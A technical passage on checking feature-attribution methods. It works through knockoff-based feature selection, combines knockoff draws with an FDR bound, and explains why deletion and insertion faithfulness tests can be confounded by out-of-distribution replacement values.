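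**Distance from the data.** An analyst who has fitted a Gaussian mixture can measure how far each path point is from the nearest cluster. In the earlier example, the row is at (1, 2) and the clusters are centered at (1, 1) and (5, 5), with variance 1 and independent features. The row's knockoff value for the first feature is 1.5.

| λ | Position | Squared distance to the nearest centre | Share of a cloud's rows that lie farther out |
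|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 1 | 61% |
| 1 | (1.5, 2) | 1.25 | 54% |
| 6 | (4, 2) | 10 | 0.7% |
| 10 | (6, 2) | 10 | 0.7% |

The row crosses the boundary at λ = 6, where it is farther from both centres than 99.3% of the rows in either cloud are from their own centre. If most of a feature's crossings are this far from the centres, its score depends on how the classifier extrapolates. Without a fitted mixture, the analyst can measure the distance from each path point to the nearest training row and compare it with the same distance for held-out rows. The calculation should include the knockoff columns because the classifier uses them.

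**Synthetic labels and artificial features.** Generating labels from a chosen rule tests the whole procedure, but the result depends on the rule. Mason and Fei used both linear and nonlinear rules, which is sensible when the true relationship is unknown. With real labels, a more limited test is to add a null feature, as Reyero Lobo and colleagues did with the breast cancer data. Theirs correlated at 0.6 with the original features. The new feature must be generated without using the label and given a knockoff like any other. The procedure can occasionally select it without having failed, since a null feature scores higher than its knockoff half of the time.

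### Combining lists from many knockoff draws

Different knockoff draws give different lists, and taking every feature that appears on any of them has no FDR guarantee. Thanasutives and colleagues combined their 100 draws with a method by Zhimei Ren and Rina Foygel Barber. In each draw, a feature that the knockoff+ rule selects at threshold t receives the value

e = p / (1 + number of W at or below −t)

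where p is the number of features, and a feature that the rule does not select receives zero. The analyst averages these values over the draws and sorts the features by their averages. The final list consists of the top R features, where R is the largest number for which the Rth average is at least p/(qR).

The proof is short. Every feature on the final list has an average of at least p/(qR), so 1/R is at most q/p times that average. Adding this up over the false discoveries gives

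share of false discoveries ≤ (q/p) × (sum of the averages of all null features)

In a single draw, the null features' values add up to at most p × V/(1 + V′), where V is the number of null features with W ≥ t and V′ is the number with W ≤ −t. The expected value of V/(1 + V′) is at most 1, so the expected sum is at most p and the FDR is at most q.

Suppose there are 64 features, q = 0.3, and every draw selects four features with no W at or below −t. Each selected feature receives 64 in that draw. A final list of four requires each feature to average at least 53.3 across draws, so the same four features must each appear in at least five sixths of the draws. If the selections vary more than that, the final list may be empty, which is a useful warning.

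### Why deletion tests share the problem

An analyst explaining one trained model cannot plant new labels without training a different model. The usual checks are therefore deletion and insertion tests, which remove or add the highest-ranked inputs first. Sarpong and Commey note that these tests need no human annotations, but the resulting curves depend on the values that replace missing inputs.

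A deletion test removes a feature by replacing its value, so the output may fall only because the altered input is unlike the training data. The test can then make the same error as the score it checks. Ewald and colleagues' model subtracts one of two identical features from the other, so it always predicts zero on real data. Deleting either feature changes the prediction, which appears to confirm the false importance that shuffling gives it.

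*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reviews several repairs, including ROAR, which retrains the model after the deletion to separate importance from the effect of unfamiliar inputs. In the example with identical features, a retrained model would still predict zero and lose no accuracy, so the false importance would disappear. But the result then applies to the retrained model rather than the original. If two columns are copies of a relevant feature, a model retrained without one of them loses no accuracy, even if the original model relied on that column alone.

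Retraining also lets the model learn from the shape of the deleted region, such as the bird-shaped hole left when the analyst blacks out a bird. A method called ROAD addresses this by filling in plausible values instead of retraining. The 2026 paper's method regenerates the input and, as a control, deletes the same number of randomly chosen parts.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) compares replacements for deleted pixels and finds that those that remove more information also push images away from the training data faster. Filling the gaps with plausible values from a generative model did not resolve this trade-off. Insertion tests have a different weakness, because they start from an unrealistic image and so favour whichever attribution method brings the model back to familiar inputs in the fewest steps.

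A method also has an advantage if it uses the same replacement as the test. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) makes this point about a method that scores parts of a text by setting their internal values to zero. If the test measures changes in probability, that method should in theory be unbeatable. The paper's test instead deletes 5% of the text at a time and records whether the predicted class flips. An early flip that persists adds more to the area under the curve than a late one, just as an early boundary crossing adds more to Swap Integral.

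Integrated gradients has a similar advantage when its baseline is zero and the test also replaces inputs with zero. Large inputs then tend to receive high attributions, and deleting them causes the largest changes. A fair test should therefore include a ranking by size alone. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains models of the Earth system, includes such a ranking for whole input fields in a forecast of Hurricane Laura, and compares the attributions with a random order.

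Even a very good result reflects only the model's output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a model may reach the same output on an altered image through different internal computations. The paper investigates this by optimising attribution maps directly for the insertion test and then examining the model's hidden layers.

An attribution method should at least beat a random order on any of these tests, but a failure to do so can be hard to interpret. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) replaced deleted features with random draws from a standard normal distribution. Averaged over its datasets, two established methods, SHAP and MAPLE, had worse insertion scores than a random order. The insertion test alone cannot show whether the attributions were worse than chance or the scores mostly reflected how the classifiers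 treat unrealistic rows.
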